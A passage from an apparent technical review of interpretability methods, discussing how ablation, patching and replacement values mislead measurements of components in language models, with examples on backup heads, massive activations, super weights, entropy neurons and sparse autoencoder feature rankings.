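Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on. They argue that the compensating components already work against the signal in the intact network, and that removing the signal releases them. Deleting the signal can't distinguish between these explanations, because it compares only two states. Distinguishing them requires weakening the signal gradually and observing the response.

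They did this in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the verdict. If such a neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner, a dose of λ sets it to

(a + a′)/2 + λ × (a − a′)/2

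A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement. If a = 3 and a′ = 1, for example, the formula becomes 2 + λ. Zero ablation is then a dose of −2, which pushes the activation well past its value for the opposite verdict.

At each dose they measured how much a later component r contributed to the right verdict, by replacing its activation with the one it had on the partner statement. The contributions followed a straight line:

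Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣ × λ

The constant ownᵣ is component r's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope γᵣ is how strongly that contribution depends on the core. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope passes the core's signal on. In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron in layer 38 has a slope of −0.73 and, for true statements, a constant of −0.33. It therefore lowers the margin of the right verdict by 1.06 in the intact model and by 0.33 when the core is neutral, and raises it by 0.40 when the core is reversed. A researcher who saw only the intact and reversed values might wrongly conclude that the damage had changed how the neuron responds to the core.

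Of the 81 later components the team tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. That proportion is weak evidence about networks in general, because the team had chosen components whose outgoing weights clearly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model.

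A quadratic fits those points even better than a straight line, with about a sixth of the error as measured by χ², although adding the curvature changed the slopes very little. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits. The results are good evidence that the response is smooth within the normal range of activations, but weaker evidence that it is linear.

The slopes also have some basis in the weights. For each component, Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely the direction the core writes to the residual stream matches the direction the component reads from it. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The alignment can't show whether a component is a counterweight or passes the signal on, and it leaves out any influence through attention patterns. It also predicted the component's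 effect in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope. Still, researchers can use it to make a reasonable guess, before damaging anything, at which components will respond most to damage.

### Where the two accounts conflict

The two accounts agree that ablating one part misleads because other parts respond. They also disagree less about dormancy than they seem to. Suppose a component has a constant of 0.5 and a slope of −0.5. It contributes nothing in the intact network at a dose of 1, and 0.5 when the core is neutral. This component fits both Gong and colleagues' definition of a dormant backup and Ahmad and colleagues' definition of an ordinary counterweight.

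The disagreement is over components that respond only after the signal has fallen by some amount. In the max example, q is 0.9 and has no effect until p drops below 0.9. If responses are proportional, researchers can nudge the core slightly in the intact network, measure the slope, and roughly predict the effect of removing the core entirely. Small nudges won't reveal thresholds, so researchers have to remove the core to find them. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their data don't rule out components with thresholds.

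They also tested GPT-2 small, with two of its three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the known circuit followed the law, and all seven acted as counterweights. The suppressing head in layer 10 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

The two studies disagree most about head 6 in layer 10, one of the documented backups. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of −0.012 for it, too small to distinguish from zero. The disagreement more likely comes from the measurements than from the one extra name mover that Gong and colleagues removed. That name mover is also in layer 10, and heads in one layer work in parallel, so removing it can't change what head 6 computes. Gong and colleagues zeroed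 the name movers and measured the head's direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues moved them towards the values for the other name and measured the head's total effect. When Ahmad and colleagues set up the reference run a second way, they found a reliable slope for all ten heads, including head 6.

Deciding between the accounts would take a single experiment that removes the same heads in many small steps, starting from the intact model, and uses the same output measure throughout. The measure would change from the first step if the response is proportional, but would stay flat at first and then start to change if there is a threshold.

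Gong and colleagues have run a coarse version of this test. They scaled the name movers down by a quarter at a time, and the output of the backups grew to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times its original size. The growth is almost perfectly linear, which favours Ahmad and colleagues. But these figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, and the average could look just as linear if each head had a sharp threshold at a different point on each prompt. Ruling that out would require plotting the steps for single heads on single prompts.

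### Release and backup side by side

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the two kinds of response separately on the same indirect-object task. They first identified the heads that suppress the name the model currently favours. They then removed other heads and split the repair into the part due to weaker suppression, the part due to changes in all other components, and a remainder due to normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, removing the ten heads that contributed most to the right name produced 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the other components for 0.51.

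The 0.51 may not all come from backups that switched on, since other components may also have been working against the answer. In a further experiment, Gupta and colleagues removed the ablated heads' signal only from the inputs of particular later heads and left it in place for the rest of the model. If a backup were a counterweight that read the signal directly, this should have been enough to change its output. The backups' contribution hardly changed or fell slightly, although it had risen after the full ablation. The suppressing heads' contribution rose. This is consistent with the suppressing heads reading the signal directly, while the backups seem to respond to something later in the model that the full ablation also changes.

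The balance between the two also changes with model size. In the Pythia family, whose models all trained on the same data, Gupta and colleagues removed heads with a combined direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. They repeated the removal with the backups held at their outputs from the intact model, and then with both the backups and the suppressing heads held that way. The table shows how much the margin fell in each case.

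| Model | Contribution removed | Nothing held | Backups held | Both held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model the margin rose slightly, so someone who ablated these heads would conclude that they work against the right answer. Most of the repair in that model came from the suppressing heads, as the jump from 0.08 to 0.73 shows. In the largest model the backups contributed more to the repair than the suppressing heads did, and the output lost about two thirds of the removed contribution.

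Ablation was therefore a better guide to these heads' direct contributions in the larger models than in the smaller ones. The trend held in a second family of models, though only this task has been examined. In Pythia-1B a single head accounted for 90% of the helpful response among the attention heads, while in Pythia-12B it took 34 heads to reach the same share, so the trend doesn't mean that large models have fewer backups. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some of the responses in the larger model cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

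### Silencing one or both hemispheres in mice

Brains provide a parallel to max(p, q). In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) recorded neurons in mice that had to remember for a few seconds which way to lick. During this delay, activity in the premotor cortex predicts the coming movement. Li and colleagues used light to silence the area in one or both hemispheres for part of the delay. The predictive activity returned quickly after they silenced one hemisphere, but not after they silenced both. When they cut the fibres joining the hemispheres, each could still maintain the activity on its own.

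Anyone who silenced only one side would have underestimated how much the memory depends on this part of the cortex. Jeurissen and colleagues saw monkeys compensate slowly over several hundred trials, but this recovery happened within a single trial, so it can't be the result of relearning the task. The same is true of any recovery in a language model, whose weights stay fixed while someone ablates its heads.

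This kind of redundancy may differ between individuals. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) recorded from both hemispheres at once and found that the organisation of these networks varied between mice.

*Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* found something closer to a backup that changes its role. After the researchers suppressed a motor area on one side of the brain, the matching area on the other side encoded eye movements towards its own side, and the recovery of those movements depended on that area.

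## Influence that travels through normalisation and attention

A backup component can respond to an ablation only if the ablation affects its input. In a transformer, this happens more easily than one would expect from the weights, because a component can affect computations that don't read its output. Normalisation divides every entry of the residual stream by the stream's overall size, so a large signal in one place shrinks the signals everywhere else. Attention lets one signal determine how much of another gets copied.

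### How normalisation couples components

Most recent language models use root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation. Before a layer reads the stream at a token, the model divides each entry by the typical size of all n entries:

normalised xᵢ = xᵢ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

Suppose the stream has only two entries, (100, 1). The divisor is about 70.7, so the second entry becomes 0.014. If an experimenter sets the first entry to zero, the divisor falls to 0.71 and the second entry becomes 1.41, a hundred times larger. This greatly changes the input to a neuron that has zero weight on the first entry and reads only the second.

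The effect is usually much smaller. In a stream of 1,000 equal entries, doubling one raises the divisor by only 0.15%. Normalisation therefore matters most for components that write large vectors, so activation strength has some relevance regardless of what a signal represents.

GPT-2 uses a variant called LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average entry before dividing. As Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the shared divisor lets each component affect almost every later one. Researchers often ignore this and estimate a head's direct effect on the logits by holding the final divisor fixed. Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate with the true direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 small. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effects.

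They then replaced the divisors with constants, one at a time, and retrained the model briefly after each replacement. The error fell to zero, because the estimate is exact when the divisors don't vary. Across four sizes of GPT-2, loss on filtered text was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than in the best comparison model, so models of this kind can work almost as well without this coupling. But replacing all the divisors at once damaged the model beyond repair, so the original GPT-2 depends on the varying divisors.

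Attribution patching was no more accurate in the models without normalisation, although researchers had expected it to be. This fits Zhang and Wang's finding that most of the method's error comes from how the whole downstream network responds rather than from any single nonlinear step.

### Attention as a switch

Suppose an attention head gives two earlier tokens equal scores, so each gets a weight of 0.50. Raising one score by 2 changes that token's weight to

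e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88

If the head copies a value of 100 from this token and 0 from the other, its output rises from 50 to 88 because a small signal has changed how much of the large value it copies. The activations at the token that supplies the 100 haven't changed, so recording them wouldn't reveal the cause.

An attention score comes from the dot product of a query and a key, so even a faint signal can raise it by 2 if the weights applied to the signal are large enough. But the same increase would barely change the output if the token already had nearly all the attention weight.

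### Massive activations and attention sinks

Some activations in language models are thousands of times larger than the rest, and they act through both normalisation and attention. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines massive activations as values above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median in their layer. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. They always appeared in the same two entries of the residual stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They arose abruptly in an early layer and stayed nearly constant until the last few layers.

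Sun and colleagues set the few massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appeared. LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, and it could no longer predict text. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect, so activation strength clearly predicted the effect of zeroing. But replacing the massive activations with their averages over other texts left accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.94%.

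The model therefore needs these values to be present but doesn't use them to carry information about the text. Measuring strength by variance instead of size wouldn't have revealed this, because the largest activation also varied far more in absolute terms, with a standard deviation of 141 compared with 0.3 for one of median size. Normalisation probably explains why that variation makes no difference. For example, the first entries of (100, 1) and (110, 1) both become 1.41 after normalisation.

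After normalisation, the residual streams of tokens with massive activations consist almost entirely of those few entries. Their keys and values are therefore nearly the same regardless of the text. In LLaMA2-7B, attention heads in later layers give these tokens most of their weight, which is why researchers call them attention sinks. A head's weights must sum to 1, so the sinks probably serve as a harmless place for a head to put its weight when it has nothing to retrieve. The heads copy almost the same vector from the sinks to every token, so it acts as a constant added to their output.

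Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by training a version of GPT-2 in which every head had an extra learned key and value to serve as the constant. It performed as well as ordinary GPT-2 and never developed massive activations. The network apparently needs the constant, and massive activations are one way to provide it.

Some massive activations may not matter. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on many more models. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each next token (lower is better).

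| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

All of these activations meet the same definition of "massive", but the effect of zeroing them ranges from almost no harm to complete collapse. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. Activations in the Gemma 3 models exceeded the limit of a common number format, about 65,500, but zeroing them did little harm to Gemma-3-12B. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would collapse. The damage tended to be worse in models where the activations grew quickly in the first layers, stayed constant, and then shrank quickly at the end, but there were exceptions.

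### Single weights that a model can't do without

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced massive activations back to individual weights. In Llama-7B, one weight in an early MLP multiplies an already large activation and writes the result to the residual stream. Setting this weight, one of about 7 billion, to zero cut average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1%. Removing 7,000 other very large weights instead, some of them larger than this one, reduced accuracy only to 69.2%.

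Part of the damage comes from the massive activation shrinking by 75%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, accuracy rose to about 50%, recovering about 42% of the loss. The rest of the damage must arise in another way, possibly through the weight's effect on other tokens.

Without the weight, the model favoured common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the" at 9.0%. Removing the weight has a large effect on nearly every prediction, so this result doesn't mean that the weight stores anything about winter. Someone who measured only this prompt could easily mistake the weight for part of a circuit for the seasons.

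Activations were a better guide to these weights than weight size was. Yu and colleagues found them by running the model on a single prompt and looking for spikes in the inputs and outputs of each MLP's last matrix. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed weights that Yu and colleagues' method had identified, and perplexity rose sharply in all five models they tried. In five other models, they removed the largest weights in the same kind of matrix, with no measurable effect. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the unaffected models, were bigger than those in OLMo-1B, one of the models where perplexity rose.

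Subramanian and colleagues conclude that not all language models have such weights. But they used a different search method on the models where they found no effect, and that method may have missed the weights. Two of those models, LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, collapsed when Owen and colleagues zeroed their massive activations. Something in these models must produce those activations, even if it isn't one of their largest weights.

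The apparent severity of the collapse also depends on the output measure. Removing two weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, but its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The damaged model could hardly have written a correct answer itself, but it could still often select one from four options.

After dividing, normalisation multiplies each entry by a learned weight, and some of these weights are critical. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that making the weight for entry 2100 of the stream four times larger in LLaMA2-13B made the model output nonsense. Changing the weights for entries 2800 and 4200 had no noticeable effect. Entry 2100 is one of the two in which Sun and colleagues found that model's massive activations. Changing its weight in the first layer did nothing, which is consistent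 with the massive activations not appearing until a few layers later.

The same concentration exists at a larger scale. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a very small number of pivotal experts, much like the one that stood out in Mixtral's first layer.

### Neurons that set confidence

A component can also change a model's confidence through normalisation without changing its top prediction. Suppose the final logits for two possible tokens are 6 and 2, which gives the first a probability of 98%. If a neuron writes a large vector in a direction that has no direct effect on the logits, it increases the divisor in the final normalisation and shrinks both logits by the same factor. If the divisor doubles, the logits become 3 and 1, and the first token's probability falls to 88%.

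*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes neurons that work this way and calls them entropy neurons (entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions are). These neurons are in the last layer and have unusually large outgoing weights, but those weights hardly promote any token over another. Training penalises large weights and would normally shrink them if they did nothing, which suggests that they have some other effect. In GPT-2 small, the neurons write almost entirely to about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions, and changes along these directions barely affect the logits.

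To confirm that the effect takes this route, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, first with the final divisor free to change and then with it held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all. The standard estimate of direct effect, which also holds the divisor fixed, would have made these neurons look unimportant.

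The largest effect occurred on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. During the repeat, they prevented one entropy neuron from rising above its average level in the first half. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents a large loss when the model is confidently wrong.

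Activation strength indicates the causal importance of entropy neurons better than direct effect does. The entropy neurons' activations changed more during the repeat than those of any other neurons in the last layer, and their outgoing weights are large. Some pruning methods multiply activation by weight size, so they would probably rank these neurons highly. Attribution patching can also detect their influence, because its gradient passes through the normalisation.

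Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, including one model with 7 billion parameters. In the GPT-2 models without normalisation, Baroni and colleagues found that these neurons no longer had any effect, as the explanation predicts. The small rise in loss in those models suggests that the neurons aren't essential to predicting text overall, though retraining may have replaced part of what they did. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, before and after models were trained to follow instructions, so these neurons probably don't explain why that training changes confidence.

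### Features that direct attention

Researchers often explain a sparse autoencoder feature by the text that activates it or the tokens it promotes. This can miss features whose main effect is on where attention goes. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for such features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 using only the models' weights.

Each feature writes in a fixed direction, and the next layer's attention heads turn that direction into a query and a key. Liu and Deng calculated the score between every feature's query and every other feature's key, then applied softmax to get simulated attention weights. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention went to ten keys. They called a feature a key hub if it received an average weight of more than 0.25 from the ten queries that attended to it most.

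They then removed these features one at a time, each on the prompt that activated it most, and measured how attention changed in the relevant head. For comparison, they removed an ordinary feature that was active at the same token and had a direction vector of the same length. The typical effect of a query specialist was 43 to 2,161 times as large as that of its comparison feature, depending on the model and layer. For key hubs, the effect was 9 to 37 times as large.

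The direction in which a feature writes therefore strongly affects attention, and neither the feature's activation nor the length of its vector shows that effect. But the ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Liu and Deng used the prompts on which the specialists were most active and didn't choose comparison features with equal activation, so some of the gap may come from activation strength. They also measured changes in attention, and a large change in one head may still have little effect on the model's output.

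Only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models promoted a recognisable group of tokens by Liu and Deng's criteria. In most layers of those models, the other features tended to interact more strongly with attention. But in the early layers of Llama, features that recognised particular input tokens sometimes interacted with attention more strongly than other features did.

### Large signals that distort the measurements

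Massive activations also affect the tools researchers use to study networks. One common tool is cosine similarity, which compares two vectors and is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a similarity of 0.9998. Without the first entry, it would be −1. Sun and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Timkey and van Schijndel found this problem in GPT-2, where a few entries with values as high as 3,000 dominated several standard measures of similarity. If those entries are nearly constant, as massive activations are, they can make two inputs look alike even when the model treats them very differently.

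*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found similar distortions in the two scores that researchers most often use to judge sparse autoencoders. One is the share of activation variance that an autoencoder reproduces. In the middle layers of ten language models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), mainly because a few tokens had massive activations. If PC1 holds 97% of the variance and an autoencoder reproduces it perfectly, the autoencoder can miss a third of the remaining variance and still score 99%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, autoencoders that reproduced 99.96% of the total variance missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

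The other score is ablation damage, or how much the model's loss rises when a feature is set to zero. It directly measures causal importance, so features that score highly ought to reflect something real about the model. If they do, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations from a different random start should find them again. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as found again if the second autoencoder had one pointing in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The table shows the percentage of features found again.

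| Model | Variance along PC1 | All features | 50 most important | 50 most important, PC1 removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8 | 6.0 | 99.5 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6 | 5.5 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 66.2 | 39.5 | 94.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9 | 6.0 | 92.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 58.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features whose ablation did the most damage did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Five of the ten models showed this pattern strongly. The two Gemma 2 models, where PC1 was less dominant, showed the opposite, and their most important features nearly always recurred.

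### Why the damage was so large

Delisle and Tan's explanation starts with the fact that an autoencoder can rebuild PC1 in infinitely many ways. Suppose the activation is 10 units along PC1. One feature pointing along PC1 can reproduce it with an activation of 10. Two features pointing 60° away from PC1 on opposite sides can also reproduce it if each has an activation of 10. Each contributes 5 units along PC1 and 8.7 units sideways, and the sideways parts cancel.

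If an experimenter removes one of these two features, the reconstruction loses 5 units along PC1. It also gains 8.7 units perpendicular to PC1, which the removed feature had been cancelling, so the language model receives a signal that was never in its activations. Removing both features leaves no perpendicular error. Removing one feature can therefore do great damage because of how this particular autoencoder divided up PC1. Another autoencoder may divide it differently and have no matching feature.

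Delisle and Tan tested which part of the error did the harm by removing only the part of each of the 50 most important features that is perpendicular to PC1. This caused 97.5% of the original damage in GPT-2 and 92.2% in Qwen. The individual effects of GPT-2's top 50 features added up to a rise in loss of 4.83, while removing 455 features together, chosen because they point partly along PC1, raised the loss by only 2.39. One would expect this gap if much of the damage from single ablations comes from breaking the cancellation between features.

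The features recur much less because the training objective does not penalise large activations. These autoencoders can use at most 64 features per token, but the objective does not favour one aligned feature over several tilted ones. In the example, the total activation is 10 with the single feature and 20 with the pair. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on total activation in GPT-2, the share of top features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the reconstruction accuracy changed by less than 1%.

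Ranking features by activation times gradient didn't avoid the problem. Only 12.5% of the top 50 features recurred in GPT-2, and none did in Qwen. In Gemma-2-9B, 16% of the top features recurred, compared with 92% when features were ranked by ablation. In GPT-2, replacing activations with their averages was no better than replacing them with zero. Replacing them only where the feature was active, with other positive values it takes, raised recurrence to 83% in GPT-2, but recurrence reached only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

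These results count against the view that intervening is enough to establish importance. The damage was real, but it reflected the autoencoder more than the language model. However, the problem mostly affects the top-ranked features. Across all features, importance and recurrence were weakly positively correlated in every model. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounted for only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 features recurred without any correction.

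Delisle and Tan's main remedy was to subtract PC1 from the activations before training an autoencoder and add it back to the output. They could also repair an existing autoencoder by excluding from the ranking any feature that pointed noticeably along PC1. This excluded no more than 4% of features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred. In GPT-2, the new top features on average did about a seventh as much damage as the old ones.

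One test of whether the new rankings were more useful was to patch five features chosen from the top 50 of each ranking, to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. This never worked with the original rankings in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. Leaving out the features aligned with PC1 raised the success rate to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where the original top features already recurred, the rate stayed at about 65%.

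## Why different interventions give different measurements

Every ablation replaces a component with some value, and different values can give very different results. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 autoencoders, which features ranked as most important depended on what replaced them. Instructions for measuring a component's effect are therefore incomplete unless they specify the replacement.

### What each replacement removes

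The simplest replacements are zero, the component's average over many inputs, and its value on another input chosen at random, which researchers call resampling. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains how the first two differ by splitting an activation into two parts:

activation = average + deviation on this input

Zero ablation removes both parts, while average ablation removes only the deviation.

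Suppose a network's output is y = 2b + 2c. Component b equals 5 on every input, while c equals 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. The table shows the average squared change in y when we replace each component.

| Replacement | Effect of replacing b | Effect of replacing c |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100 | 4 |
| Average | 0 | 4 |
| Value from a random input | 0 | 8 |

b is 25 times as important as c under zero ablation but has no importance under average ablation. Both results are correct, because the output would fall by 10 without b, but b carries no information about the input, so a constant can replace it. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B behave much like b, since zeroing them ruined the model and replacing them with their averages did no harm. Resampling doubles the effect of c because the new value has the wrong sign half the time, and a wrong sign moves y by 4 instead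 of 2.

The replacement value also affects which measure of activation strength seems to predict causal importance well. Component b's activation is larger than c's but doesn't vary, so size ranks the two correctly for zero ablation, and variance does for average ablation.

Any of these replacements can put the network in a state it would never reach by itself. Zero may lie far outside a component's normal range, as it does for b. The average can be abnormal too. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes a pair of neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle and whose average is the circle's centre, a combination the pair never produces. Resampling inserts a value that the component does take, but that value may be inconsistent with activations elsewhere in the network. If the prompt mentions Mary and the inserted value comes from a prompt about Anna, later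 layers receive evidence for both names.

### Choosing the least harmful constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into two kinds. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component conveyed about the input. Spoofing is the harm caused when the replacement conveys information that is false or inconsistent with the other components. They argue that a measure of importance should capture deletion, based on how well the model could perform without the component's information.

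Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component with the constant a\* that does the least damage:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with A = a, intact model)

L measures how far apart the two models' predictions are. There is no formula for a\*, so Li and Janson start from the component's average and improve it by gradient descent.

No replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage than a\*, the constant that does the least damage. Zero and the average are also constants, so they do at least as much damage as a\*. Resampling uses many values, and its damage is the average of what each would do as a constant, so it can't do less damage than a\* either. Since a\* also carries no information about the input, Li and Janson attribute any additional damage to spoofing.

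The comparison used the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components matched the ranking produced by patching in activations from a prompt with different names.

| Replacement | Damage from a\* as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
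| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, about 90% of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable without giving the model any information about the prompt.

The replacement also changed how good a known circuit looked. Li and Janson compared a circuit that researchers had found by hand for this task with circuits from an automated search. The manual circuit looked close to the best possible under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had 29% less error. It looked poor under the other methods, where the search found circuits with fewer connections and 84% to 85% less error.

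Optimal ablation can also change where a behaviour appears to be located. In a test of factual recall, Li and Janson hid the subject of a prompt from GPT-2 XL and then restored the attention layers at the last token, a few at a time. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability when they hid the subject with an optimal constant. With random noise, the best group of five layers recovered only 20.2%, and the middle layers seemed to contribute more.

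Li and Janson acknowledge that every possible constant may mislead the model slightly, so the method can leave some spoofing. When they ablate everything outside a circuit, they also fit the constants to the task, so the constants may account for part of the circuit's success. The result also depends on the prompts. If the right answer is always "Paris", a constant can replace the component that supplies it, and the component will look unimportant. Like other ablations of a single component, the method can't reveal backup components.

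### How often the choice matters

Zero and average ablation often give similar results. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced the activations of a random half of the attention neurons in four models. Mistral-7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 48.0% with zeros, 49.7% with averages and 51.3% with each neuron's most common value. This similarity is expected because most of these neurons have activations centred on zero. Values from random inputs lowered accuracy much further, to between 17.9% and 27.0%.

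The agreement can extend to components chosen for their importance. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics. Performance dropped by 40.6% when their outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with averages, compared with 6.0% for five random heads. Removing the selected units in the grammar experiment also did about the same damage with either method. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small ranked highest for factual recall under zero ablation, average ablation and swapping activations between prompts, although the sizes of the effects differed.

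Other tests depend much more on the replacement value. When Gong and colleagues looked for the documented backup heads by ablating one head at a time, the AUC was 0.603 with zeros as the replacement and 0.753 with averages, so part of single ablation's poor performance came from the choice of zero. Co-ablation varied less, scoring between 0.941 and 0.974 with four different replacements. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons in its first experiment.

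The choice of replacement matters most when researchers keep a circuit and replace everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), removing the components of interest gave results within seven percentage points of each other for zeros, averages and resampling. Keeping only those components preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with resampling. Zeroing looks better partly because it also deletes the components that normally oppose the answer. This can raise the right token's score above its level in the intact model, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the circuit.

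### Patching measures a contrast, ablation a level

Patching in a component's value from a contrasting prompt can give a different result from removing the component, even in a network that only adds. Suppose a network computes y = p + q and answers "yes" if y is positive and "no" if it is negative. On prompt A, p and q both equal 1, so y = 2 and the answer is "yes". On prompt B, both equal −0.5, so y = −1 and the answer is "no".

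Patching p from prompt A into prompt B raises y from −1 to 0.5, which flips the answer. Setting p to zero on prompt B raises y only to −0.5, so the answer stays "no". Both interventions give the same results for q. Each component therefore looks sufficient to change the decision under patching but dispensable under ablation.

This is a small case of a construction in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*. If a component has activation a on the prompt under study, a′ on the contrasting prompt, and outgoing weight w, then

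change from patching = w × (a′ − a)

change from ablation = −w × a

The constant component b is the reverse case. Patching it changes nothing but zeroing it changes a lot, so neither quantity limits the other. The two measurements differ even though nothing in the example responds to damage, so a gap between patching and ablation is not enough to show that a network has backups.

The paper ablates components by editing weights. Removing a direction from a component's output weights has exactly the same effect as removing it from the component's activation during a run, so this choice of method doesn't explain the disagreement. In tests of the two procedures on five small transformers, their results differed by at most 0.000008 logits.

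The transformers had to look up a value by its key, and a marker indicated whether the prompt contained the key itself or a code for it. In one network, patching the first MLP layer between the two formats flipped the answer in 85% of cases. But when the same layer's weights were edited to remove the relevant directions, 57% of answers were still correct. The layer was usually sufficient to change the answer, but often not necessary for a correct one.

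In another network, the type of error depended on how much the experimenter removed. Removing one head's contribution made the network treat 93% of plain keys as codes, while it still handled 96% of codes correctly. Also removing the contribution of the MLP in the same layer reversed the error. The network then treated 98% of codes as plain keys and handled nearly all plain keys correctly. Someone who ran only one of these ablations would draw the wrong conclusion about which format the layer handles. The additive theory doesn't predict this reversal when its conditions hold, but here the MLP receives the head's output through normalisation, and the larger ablation also clearly violated one of the conditions.

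### How path patching isolates a route

Path patching, which confines a change to the route from a sending component to a receiving one, takes three steps in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect-object task:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a contrasting prompt, and store the activations.
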